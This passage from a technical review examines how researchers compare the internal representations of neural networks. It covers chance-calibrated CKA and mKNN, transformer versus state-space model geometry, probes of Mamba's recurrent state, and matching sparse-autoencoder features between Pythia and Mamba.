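The CKA columns are close to a worst case, because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles of one model's inputs:

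chance CKA = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ are the variances along the principal directions, and P measures effective dimension. Random numbers of width 4,096, measured on 1,024 inputs, have an effective dimension of about 819, which again gives a chance CKA of 0.8. The lopsided model in the previous section, with a spread of 10 in one direction and 2 in each of twenty others, has an effective dimension of only 3.1. Two such models would have a chance CKA of 0.003. The chance level therefore has to be measured for the specific activations being compared, because a model's width doesn't determine it.

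Width also inflates CKA when two models have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two models that share half their variance. With unlimited inputs, their CKA would be 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs it rises towards 1 as the models get wider. In tests of image networks from the same family on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance rose with the networks' total width (correlation 0.88).

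### Deep models get more attempts

Researchers usually don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while a 32-layer model and a 40-layer model have 1,280. Chance alone tends to make the highest of 1,280 scores larger than the highest of 144.

To see by how much, let μ be the average chance score and σ its spread, and suppose that a single pair exceeds μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²). With M pairs, the probability that at least one does so is at most M times as large, even if the layers are correlated. This limit only drops below 1 once t passes σ√(2 ln M). Gröger and colleagues add up the remaining probability beyond that point and get

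E[best score] ≤ μ + σ(√(2 ln M) + 1/√(2 ln M))

That is at most 3.5σ above average for 144 pairs and 4.0σ for 1,280. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Still, in simulations with pure noise, the best CKA was clearly higher for 128-layer models than for 2-layer models. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so their scores rise for both reasons.

This derivation uses the same average chance score μ for every layer pair. In real models, the chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, and the main objection to Gröger and colleagues' conclusion is based on this variation.

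### Calibrating by shuffling

Their remedy, null calibration, works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, the steps are:

1. Score every pair of layers with the inputs correctly matched, and keep the highest score, T.
2. Put the inputs of the second model in a random order, using the same order for all of its layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
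4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some 200 to 500 times, with a new order each time.
5. Sort T together with all the shuffled maxima, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.80 and 0.75 if the threshold is 0.40, while a perfect score stays at 1.

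Shuffling breaks only the link between the models and preserves each model's own geometry, including its width and dominant directions. All layers share one shuffled order because a model's layers are related to each other, and separate shuffles would destroy that relation and give the wrong distribution of maxima. Calibrating each layer pair and then taking the best is also not enough. When Gröger and colleagues tried this on noise, the result still rose with depth, because the selection happened after the correction.

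If two models are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. An auditor whose test set has five paraphrases of each prompt would have to shuffle each set of paraphrases as a group, because they would otherwise count as independent evidence. Shuffling is fast. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

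### The test on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. They paired each of 12 language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with each of 17 image transformers, for 204 model pairs, and used the best-matching layers in each pair. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

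| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears while the evidence for local convergence survives, and they found the same split when they compared video networks with the language models. Some evidence for global convergence remains, since 0.45 is not zero. The similarity itself also remained, with all 204 pairs beating the shuffled scores on both kinds of measure, but its increase with capability weakened. The 204 pairs are less evidence than they may seem, because they involve only 12 language models from three families.

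mKNN only checks which inputs are neighbours. Suppose that in one model the three nearest neighbours of a photograph are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and in another the same three are at 1, 8 and 9. mKNN gives full marks. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel also looks only at nearby inputs, but it depends on how near they are, and Gröger and colleagues found no alignment on it after calibration. So the models increasingly agree about who is near whom, but not about the distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

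They describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models with identical geometry must have identical neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The Platonic hypothesis therefore implies the Aristotelian one, and evidence for the weaker Aristotelian claim can't refute the Platonic one. The description also fits because Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on mKNN, which calibration hardly changes.

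### How local is a neighbourhood?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is about 1%. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% would be 150,000 inputs, too many to count as close neighbours. With few photographs, two models may agree that a car's nearest neighbour is the only other car. With millions, the image network may pick a different car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

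Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding more images and captions. For an image network (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA), mKNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the growth of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall. When k was set to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable. Similarly, the trend toward greater overlap in more capable models disappeared among a million pairs at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000.

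Their reading is that the "local" agreement that survives calibration is really coarse agreement about categories. That seems right for images and text, but their comparison also suggests a use for the rate of decline. Shi and colleagues measured it on photographs with captions, from 256 up to 16,384 of them:

| Models compared | Fall in overlap when the collection doubles |
|---|---|
| Same small language model, different seeds | about 1% |
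| Two image networks | about 14% |
| Image network and language model | about 33% |
| Unrelated models | 50% |

The percentages follow from the median slopes reported at k = 10. An mKNN score on one collection measures how much two models agree at one scale. How fast the score falls indicates how fine the agreement is, which matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether two models both distinguish a request for medical advice from a slightly different request for poison. In the same study, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were comparable across collections of different sizes if k/n was the same, so a report of mKNN should state both k and n.

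Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend has continued, using 55 language models, including some stronger than any that Huh and colleagues had used. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average would have. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. These comparisons all kept the image network fixed, which may itself limit how high the similarity score can go.

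Longer captions didn't close the gap between images and text either. On ImageNet photographs, similarity stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, image and language models were 83% to 92% as similar as two image networks when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% as similar when measured with RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so it mostly measured the coarse layout, on which the models agree. These results concern how similar the models are, and they don't conflict with the finding that calibrated CKA rises little with capability.

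The disagreement seems friendly. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, for discussing it openly with them.

### Structure or geometry

The comparison between CKA and mKNN changes two things at once. CKA is global and uses distances (or similarities), while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of neighbours. In a preprint from September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that Gröger and colleagues therefore can't tell which difference matters. They fill in the missing combinations:

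| | Which inputs are linked | Whether the distances agree too |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mKNN | mKNN, weighted by distance agreement |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by distance agreement |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with the smallest total link length, and it always has n − 1 links. The global measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. It ignores the lengths of the links, just as mKNN ignores the distances to neighbours.

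On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, spanning-tree overlap rose with model capacity much as mKNN did, and across pairs the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ here is a tolerance rather than a threshold. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. The average local score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value at these settings, and the global score to 83%, 35% and 6%. Some fall is inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score. The more interesting result is that the increase with capacity flattened too, at both scales. They conclude that structure converges, locally and globally, and that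 geometry does so much less.

I think the flattening at the strictest settings is weak evidence, as it would be in any such design, because the score then depends on the few links whose lengths happen to agree within about a percent. The larger problem is that a spanning tree may not measure global structure at all.

The six inputs from the previous section form the same three tight pairs in both models, but the pairs are arranged differently. Each model's tree has three short links within pairs and two long links between pairs. The short links are the same in both models and the long ones are all different, so the overlap is three links out of five, or 0.6, even though the models have only the pairs in common.

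Shi and colleagues show in their October 2026 preprint that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and language models they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so spanning-tree overlap mostly repeats mKNN at k = 1. The remaining links, which carry information about the larger arrangement, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. This suggests that the models share some global structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the remaining links match more often as models grow, so whether global structure is converging remains open.

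Two models could share structure but differ in geometry if they put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently, as a map projection can exaggerate long distances. One smooth rule would then convert the distances in one model into those in the other. For the pairs of models tested, allowing any rule that preserves order explained only about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy beyond what a simple linear conversion explained. Most of the discrepancy comes from scattered differences in the distances between particular pairs of inputs.

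### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also object to how the maximum is calibrated. The highest shuffled CKA tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers where the models match best. The procedure can then subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score.

Suppose a small language model matches an image network best at a middle layer, with a CKA of 0.40 where chance is 0.10, and the highest chance level at any of its layers is 0.20. A larger model also matches best at a middle layer, with a CKA of 0.50 where chance is 0.10, but its highest chance level is 0.45. Calibrating the middle layers alone gives 0.33 for the small model and 0.44 for the large one. Calibrating each model's best score against its highest chance level instead gives about 0.25 and 0.09, which reverses the trend even though the middle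 layers' CKA scores are the same.

One study tested this in four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over 17 image networks.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
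| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend thus disappears again in three families but not in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the chance level. With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. This weakens the claim that global convergence is an artefact, but doesn't establish that it is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it would not.

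The studies disagree about how much calibration changes debiased CKA, the corrected estimator, and the conflict remains unexplained. Debiased CKA has an expected chance score of zero at any width, so calibration should change it very little. By Shi and colleagues' formula, its shuffled scores on 1,024 inputs have a standard deviation of 0.0014, and they found that calibration moved its trend by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Their study compared models across families and by capability instead of within families and by size, which may account for some of the difference.

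Even the mKNN trend depends on how activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. Shi and colleagues found that, with clipping, similarity to image networks at the middle layer rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family, with a correlation of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When they skipped clipping and only scaled each activation to unit length, similarity fell with size, and the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. This is one family at one depth, but it means that anyone claiming convergence has to specify the preprocessing along with the measure, the layers, the number of inputs and k.

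## What do transformers and state-space models share inside?

The trends in the previous section come almost entirely from transformers, so it is unclear whether networks that process text differently also end up with similar activations. State-space models are a good test, because they can match transformers of the same size on many language tasks without using attention.

The main comparison, a September 2026 preprint by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, covers two transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two SSMs (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B) and a hybrid, Jamba2-3B, which interleaves Mamba and transformer blocks. Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer, as do Falcon and FalconMamba, so the researchers could compare each pair token by token.

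### How evenly the activations spread

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran each model on 1,500 passages of educational web text and recorded the residual stream at every layer, which gave about 500,000 activations per layer. They computed three measures of how evenly these activations spread over the available directions. The measures need only one model at a time, so they also work for Jamba2, which isn't paired with another model.

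RankMe is a measure of effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, used it to predict without any labels how well a network's representations would serve later tasks. It starts from the singular values σᵢ of the activation table, which reflect the spread along each direction:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ

If the activations spread equally along m directions and not at all along the others, RankMe is m.

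IsoScore measures isotropy, meaning how close the variance is to being equal in all directions. The definition that Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, give has several steps, but it simplifies to

IsoScore = (P − 1) / (d − 1), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here d is the width, and P is the effective dimension that also determines the chance level of CKA. IsoScore is 1 when every direction has the same variance and 0 when all the variance is in one direction.

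The share of the first principal component is its variance divided by the total variance, λ₁/Σλ.

A single large direction affects the three measures very differently. The lopsided model from the earlier discussion of CKA makes a good example:

| Model of width 21 | RankMe | IsoScore | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread in every direction | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Spread of 10 in one direction, 2 in twenty others | 18.1 | 0.11 | 56% |

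RankMe hardly changes because it uses the spreads directly. IsoScore squares the variances, which are already squared spreads, so one direction can dominate the score.

The real SSMs and transformers differed sharply. The SSMs had a higher RankMe than transformers of the same size at all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores and much larger first-component shares at every size, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 fitted the same pattern. The choice of text hardly mattered, as each measure varied by about 1% or less at any layer across five samples.

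In Jamba2, each attention layer lowered RankMe and raised the first-component share, and the Mamba layers after it gradually reversed these changes. This is probably the best evidence that attention causes the difference, because both kinds of layer are in the same model and were trained together.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also write that IsoScore increases after Jamba2's attention layers, which is almost certainly a slip. They describe the change as a move towards the geometry of a transformer, and transformers have low IsoScores. The formula also suggests that IsoScore falls. If the first component holds a share q of the variance, P can't exceed 1/q², however evenly the rest is spread. In a model of width 2,560, raising q from 10% to 30% lowers the highest possible IsoScore from about 0.04 to 0.004. IsoScore could still rise if the remaining variance became much more even, but that would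 normally raise RankMe, which fell.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) examined trained and untrained models to find out whether design or training makes tokens similar to one another inside a model. They measured the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a 2,000-token context. In trained transformers, it was around 0.9 (GPT-Neo) and 0.7 (Pythia) through most layers, compared with 0.3 in Mamba-2 and 0.1 in Mamba, which are both state-space models (SSMs). With random weights, it was 0.75 to 1 in GPT-Neo and 0 to 0.25 in Mamba-2. They conclude that similarity among tokens is built into transformers, whereas SSMs acquire it in training.

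However, cosine similarity depends heavily on the average activation. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's average activation range from −32 to 198. An average that far from zero makes all activations point in roughly the same direction, and subtracting it can bring the average cosine similarity from near 1 to near 0. IsoScore is unaffected by the average activation. The results from untrained models are therefore evidence of some architectural difference, but not necessarily the one IsoScore measures.

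Hoang and colleagues also found a difference that doesn't match the split between transformers and SSMs. They measured how far each layer's activations depart from the midpoint between those of the layers on either side. The average was 0.19 for Mamba, 0.28 for Pythia, 0.98 for GPT-Neo and 1.93 for Mamba-2, so the two SSMs had the lowest and highest scores. Mamba-2's score may be higher only because its activations are larger, since multiplying all activations by ten would multiply the score by ten.

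### Where the two designs match

If SSMs spread their activations over more directions, one might expect those activations to be harder to compress. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this with autoencoders, networks that squeeze each activation through a bottleneck of r numbers and then rebuild it. For each layer and several values of r, they did the following:

1. Train an autoencoder on the activations of about 4 million tokens.
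2. Replace one token's activation with the rebuilt version and let the model finish its computation.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities moved from p to p′, using the KL divergence Σ p log(p/p′).

The damage varied across layers in much the same way in Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. The correlation between the two curves was 0.857 at r = 64 and 0.911 at r = 512. These figures leave out the last layer, where Mamba was far more sensitive than Pythia. The concordance correlation, which also drops when two curves have the same shape but different levels, was lower, at 0.638 for r = 64 and 0.830 for r = 512. The designs are therefore fairly similar in which layers are fragile, but less so in how much damage a tight bottleneck does.

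Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call the match surprising, given the difference in geometry. It's less surprising if the difference comes mostly from one dominant direction, because that direction takes up only one of the autoencoder's r numbers. A model with such a direction can have a very low IsoScore and still need about as many numbers as a model without one.

They limited linear probes in a similar way, by making each probe reduce the activation to r numbers before classifying it. The probes had to identify the object of a fact from LAMA, a dataset that matches facts with sentences from Wikipedia. In "Historical records of Western culture in Europe begin with Ancient Greece and Ancient Rome", for example, the relation is "continent" and the object is Europe. Probes with the same r reached similar accuracy in the two designs at every layer. Removing the leading principal components also lowered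 accuracy by similar amounts in both designs, so the transformers' dominant direction doesn't seem to carry extra factual information.

The test is easier than it sounds, though, because the activation comes from the last token of the object, so a probe can often succeed by identifying the word the model has just processed. The result is good evidence that the identity of the current word takes up a similar number of dimensions in both designs, but much weaker evidence about stored facts. Testing for those would require reading the activation before the object appears in the text.

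To compare the activations directly, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz first whitened them, so that a dominant direction could not determine the CKA score. They multiplied each table X by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of that model's activations at that layer on 10,000 tokens of general text. This gives general text equal variance in every direction. They did not whiten each relation separately, since that would have removed the structure they wanted to compare. With whitening, CKA between Pythia and Mamba was much higher for sentences that express the same relation, such as a person's occupation, than for general text. Without whitening, it was still higher within relations (0.78) than on general text (0.52). Both figures are averages over layers, with each layer matched to the most similar layer of the other model.

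Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used the plain CKA formula and report no chance level, which matters because the two scores were computed from different numbers of inputs. LAMA has roughly 1,000 facts or fewer per relation. Both models have a width of 2,048, and if their activations spread evenly, chance CKA would be about 0.67 with 1,000 inputs and 0.17 with 10,000. Whitening pushes activations towards this even spread, which is the worst case. The unwhitened gap is more reliable because a dominant direction keeps chance CKA low. The scores changed very little on new samples, but a bias that depends on the number of inputs would also recur. A run with shuffled inputs would show how much of the gap is real.

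The evidence for neighbour overlap is stronger. With k = 10 and 10,000 tokens, the chance level of mKNN is 0.001, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found high overlap between Pythia and Mamba at corresponding depths. Falcon and FalconMamba showed the same pattern. Similarly, when Gröger and colleagues compared image and language models, neighbours matched better than distances did. Word identity may explain part of the overlap, since the nearest neighbours of one "the" could be other occurrences of "the" in both models.

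The match appears early in training. Pythia is the only one of these models with public intermediate versions, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared those with the finished Mamba. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through Pythia's training, CKA and mKNN were already about as high as at the end. IsoScore and the first-component share settled at about 25%, and RankMe rose and then fell. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Pythia and OLMo models with up to 12 billion parameters, also found that the geometry does not change in a single direction during training. The early match suggests that the shared neighbourhoods may reflect fairly simple regularities of text, which models learn first.

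A useful baseline would be how alike two Pythia models with different seeds are on the same measures. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* includes such a baseline, with eight seeds per design, but for two-layer transformers and older recurrent networks on synthetic tasks.

### Reading the recurrent state

All of these results concern the residual stream. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz deliberately left out Mamba's recurrent state, so two models could match closely on their measures and still retain quite different information from a text.

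Several groups have measured the internal state of state-space models, with results that seem to conflict at first. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the final state of Mamba-130M into one vector per sentence and found that the vectors for unrelated sentences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 (0.9992 on a second set). A probe for whether a sentence is grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Probes on the model's token outputs did better, with a Matthews correlation of about 0.25, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the raw state is nearly the same for every sentence.

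Their own results suggest this is too strong. In a single run, a probe on the same kind of vector reached 79.0% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 80.5% and 84.4% for two ways of using the token outputs, so the state must contain some information about the sentence. A large offset common to all sentences would produce a cosine near 1 even if the small differences around it were informative.

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) recovered far more from a Mamba model of the same size. They froze the model, copied its recurrent state and the small buffer kept by its convolution into a second Mamba model, and trained the second model to write out the original text. The rebuilt text scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original on passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 tokens and 66.6 on 256. A simple probe on an averaged state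 can therefore miss much of what the state contains.

Numbers were left out most often. In 256-token passages of news text, the rebuilt version omitted 50.8% of them with the 130-million-parameter model and 22.7% with a 1.4-billion-parameter one. Hossain and colleagues suggest this is because individual numbers are rare in the training data. The model that rebuilds the text may also exaggerate the difference between numbers and other words, because it is a language model and can guess ordinary words that the state has lost, but not numbers.

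The state and the residual stream can also hold different content at the same moment. Wang and Reid read both with a Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives to estimate how a change at one point affects the model's last layer on average. This turns either an activation or a state into a ranking of vocabulary words. They then checked whether known intermediate concepts ranked near the top. For example, a question about the US state where the Space Needle is located involves Seattle, although the question never names the city. The scores for Mamba-2, on a scale from 0 to 1, include the following:

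| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

As a control, Wang and Reid scrambled the coordinates of the state before combining it with the residual stream. The combined score for two-step questions fell from 0.679 to 0.431, below that of the residual stream alone. For poetry it fell only from 0.114 to 0.092, so the lens recovers very little there.

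In the Space Needle question, Seattle ranked first in the model's recurrent state at layer 28 from the landmark's name until the end. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned only at the last token. An auditor who read only the residual stream at that point would have concluded that the model no longer represented the city. The opposite happened in a question about the emerald's month as a birthstone, where May appeared in the residual stream but never in the recurrent state's top 100.

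Comparing the amount of memory is harder. Near the end of an 80-word list, the lens found an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1's states and 6.7 in Mamba-2's, but only 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream. Pythia also keeps earlier tokens in its attention cache, which the lens did not read, so the lower count doesn't mean that it stores less. The count also depends on how many layers the lens reads. For Mamba-1 it was 0.3 with a few layers and 7.5 with 63.

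A model may also detect that something matters without storing it. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studied this in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A Mamba layer computes a number called the gate from the current token's activation. A high gate value nearly erases the old state and writes the new token into it, and a low one leaves the state almost unchanged. The models received a name and then had to find that person's number in a long phonebook. Because the name came first, they did not have to store the whole phonebook, yet they often failed. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

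Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values for the ten tokens of the phone number from a run with the word "target" into a run without it, which raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked version. Probes showed that the unmarked version failed because the model distinguished the right entry too late. Without the marker, the residual stream took nearly ten layers to clearly separate that entry from the others, and the gates reflected the distinction only several layers later, after many of the layers that matter most for storing the number. A probe on the residual stream could therefore show that the model had found the right entry even though its state had not retained the number.

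### Quantities with no counterpart

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) offers a theory of why memory differs between transformers and state-space models. In its setting, a model reads a stream of inputs and noisy responses, estimates the hidden rule that links them, and predicts the next response. Each response may belong to an earlier input, so the model also has to identify which input it belongs to.

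If the right input is always a fixed number of steps back, an SSM can reach the same rate of error as attention with less memory. A short convolution picks up the input, and the state stores only the running estimate. If the model has to find the input by its content, softmax attention has the advantage because it keeps the earlier tokens and can choose among them when the query arrives. An SSM has to keep every candidate separate in its state before then, and must be exponentially wider to reach the same rate of error. The proofs cover simplified versions of both designs with the best possible weights. Experiments with LLaMA-type transformers and Mamba-2 were consistent with the proofs.

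This difference explains why some measurements don't carry over. An SSM has no stored tokens to attend to, but one can unroll its recurrence to see how much each earlier input contributes to the current output:

yₜ = Σ Cₜ(AₜAₜ₋₁⋯Aₛ₊₁)Bₛxₛ + Dₜxₜ, summed over all s ≤ t

The factors in front of xₛ resemble attention weights, but they can be negative and needn't sum to one. Their entropy is therefore undefined until a researcher chooses how to normalise them, and its value depends on that choice. A transformer has no gate of this kind. It also has no state of fixed size, so a probe fitted to the whole attention cache of a 100-token prompt has the wrong number of inputs for a 200-token prompt.

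*Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mamba effectively uses 892 tokens of context and a LLaMA-type transformer only 235, but it measures the two differently. For Mamba, it counts tokens with a gradient above 10% of the maximum, and for the transformer, it measures how far back attention weights exceed 0.01. The same gradient measure would have worked for both, since gradients exist in both designs. The paper's "hidden state" figures for Mamba come from layer outputs instead of the recurrent state. Both models also had random weights, so the results don't describe trained language models.

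The table sorts the main quantities by how they compare between pure transformers and pure SSMs.

| Quantity | Comparison | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of tokens | Persists | Word identity may explain part of it |
| Output damage under compression | Persists | Levels differ at tight bottlenecks, and Mamba's last layer is more fragile |
| Dimensions a probe needs to identify an object | Persists | The probe reads the object's own token |
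| CKA within one relation | Probably persists | No chance level yet |
| CKA on general text | Partial match | 0.52 without whitening or calibration |
| RankMe, IsoScore, first-component share | Differ | A hybrid moves back and forth between the two patterns |
| Amount of earlier text retained | No common measure yet | SSMs keep it in the state, transformers in the cache |
| Attention entropy and distance | Undefined in SSMs | A substitute requires a choice of normalisation |
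| Recurrent state and gate values | Undefined in transformers | Hybrids have them only in their SSM layers |

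## Do networks of different design learn the same features?

The scores in the previous section compare whole activations. A CKA of 0.52 between Pythia and Mamba doesn't show which properties of a text both models represent, or whether one represents something the other doesn't. To find out, researchers break each model's activations into features and look for pairs across the models that respond to the same text.

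### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to rebuild activations. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) use the following form for an activation x, leaving aside constant offsets in the decoder:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)  and  x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so feature i is either off or active to some degree. The vector wᵢ and the offset bᵢ determine what it responds to, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training goes as follows:

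1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and save its activations at one layer.
2. Encode and rebuild a batch of these activations.
3. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).
4. Adjust w, b and d slightly to lower the loss, and repeat with a new batch.

The loss adds the reconstruction error to an L1 penalty, which increases with feature activity, so a feature stays on only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose one feature of unit length could account for a component of size a. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's activity and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty switches weak features off, as intended, but it also makes strong features λ/2 weaker than they should be.

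*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites findings that identically trained SAEs learn different features from one training run to the next, and that dictionaries split features and absorb general ones into specific ones. For example, one dictionary might have a single entry for dogs where another has separate entries for puppies and guard dogs. An entry for animals might fail to respond to horses because horses have their own entry.

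When both dictionaries describe the same model, one can compare their directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. For each feature of a reference SAE, it counts how many of the other SAEs contain a match, meaning a feature whose d vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the reference feature's. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also testing whether removing the matched features has the same effect on the model's output. On the image network DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

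A researcher can compare features across two models by running both on the same text and checking whether the features are active on the same tokens. Comparing the features' directions doesn't work, because the two models' coordinates don't correspond.

### Matching Pythia's features with Mamba's

Wang and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They then ran the models on 1 million tokens of web text and recorded how active each feature was on each token. For every Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most:

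score of Pythia feature i = max over Mamba features j of corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here v is a feature's list of 1 million activity values. A score of 1 means the two features rise and fall together perfectly.

Even two SAEs trained on the same model don't learn exactly the same features, so Wang and colleagues needed baselines for Mamba's score. They repeated the search with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model, and with a Pythia model trained from another seed.

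| What Pythia's features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The average match between Pythia's features and Mamba's was 0.26 below perfect, but changing only the SAE produced a gap of 0.19. Training the language model from a new seed added 0.05, and changing the design added another 0.02. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the Pythia model trained from a different seed. Matching features also sat at corresponding depths. For example, a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of SAE features.

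McCann's much lower correlations between Pythia seeds don't necessarily contradict this. He applied one fixed dictionary to two models after a rotation and compared the same entry in both, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary for each model and took the best match from hundreds of thousands of entries.

The features that matched best, with correlations near 1, are simple ones that typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features with a more complex theme mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples. The researchers, and GPT-4o as a rater, found no clear meaning in most features that scored below about 0.2. Features that identify the current word therefore account for much of the 0.74 average, and may also account for much of the neighbour overlap between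 Mamba and Pythia. The evidence is weaker for complex features, such as one for deception, which an auditor is more likely to care about.

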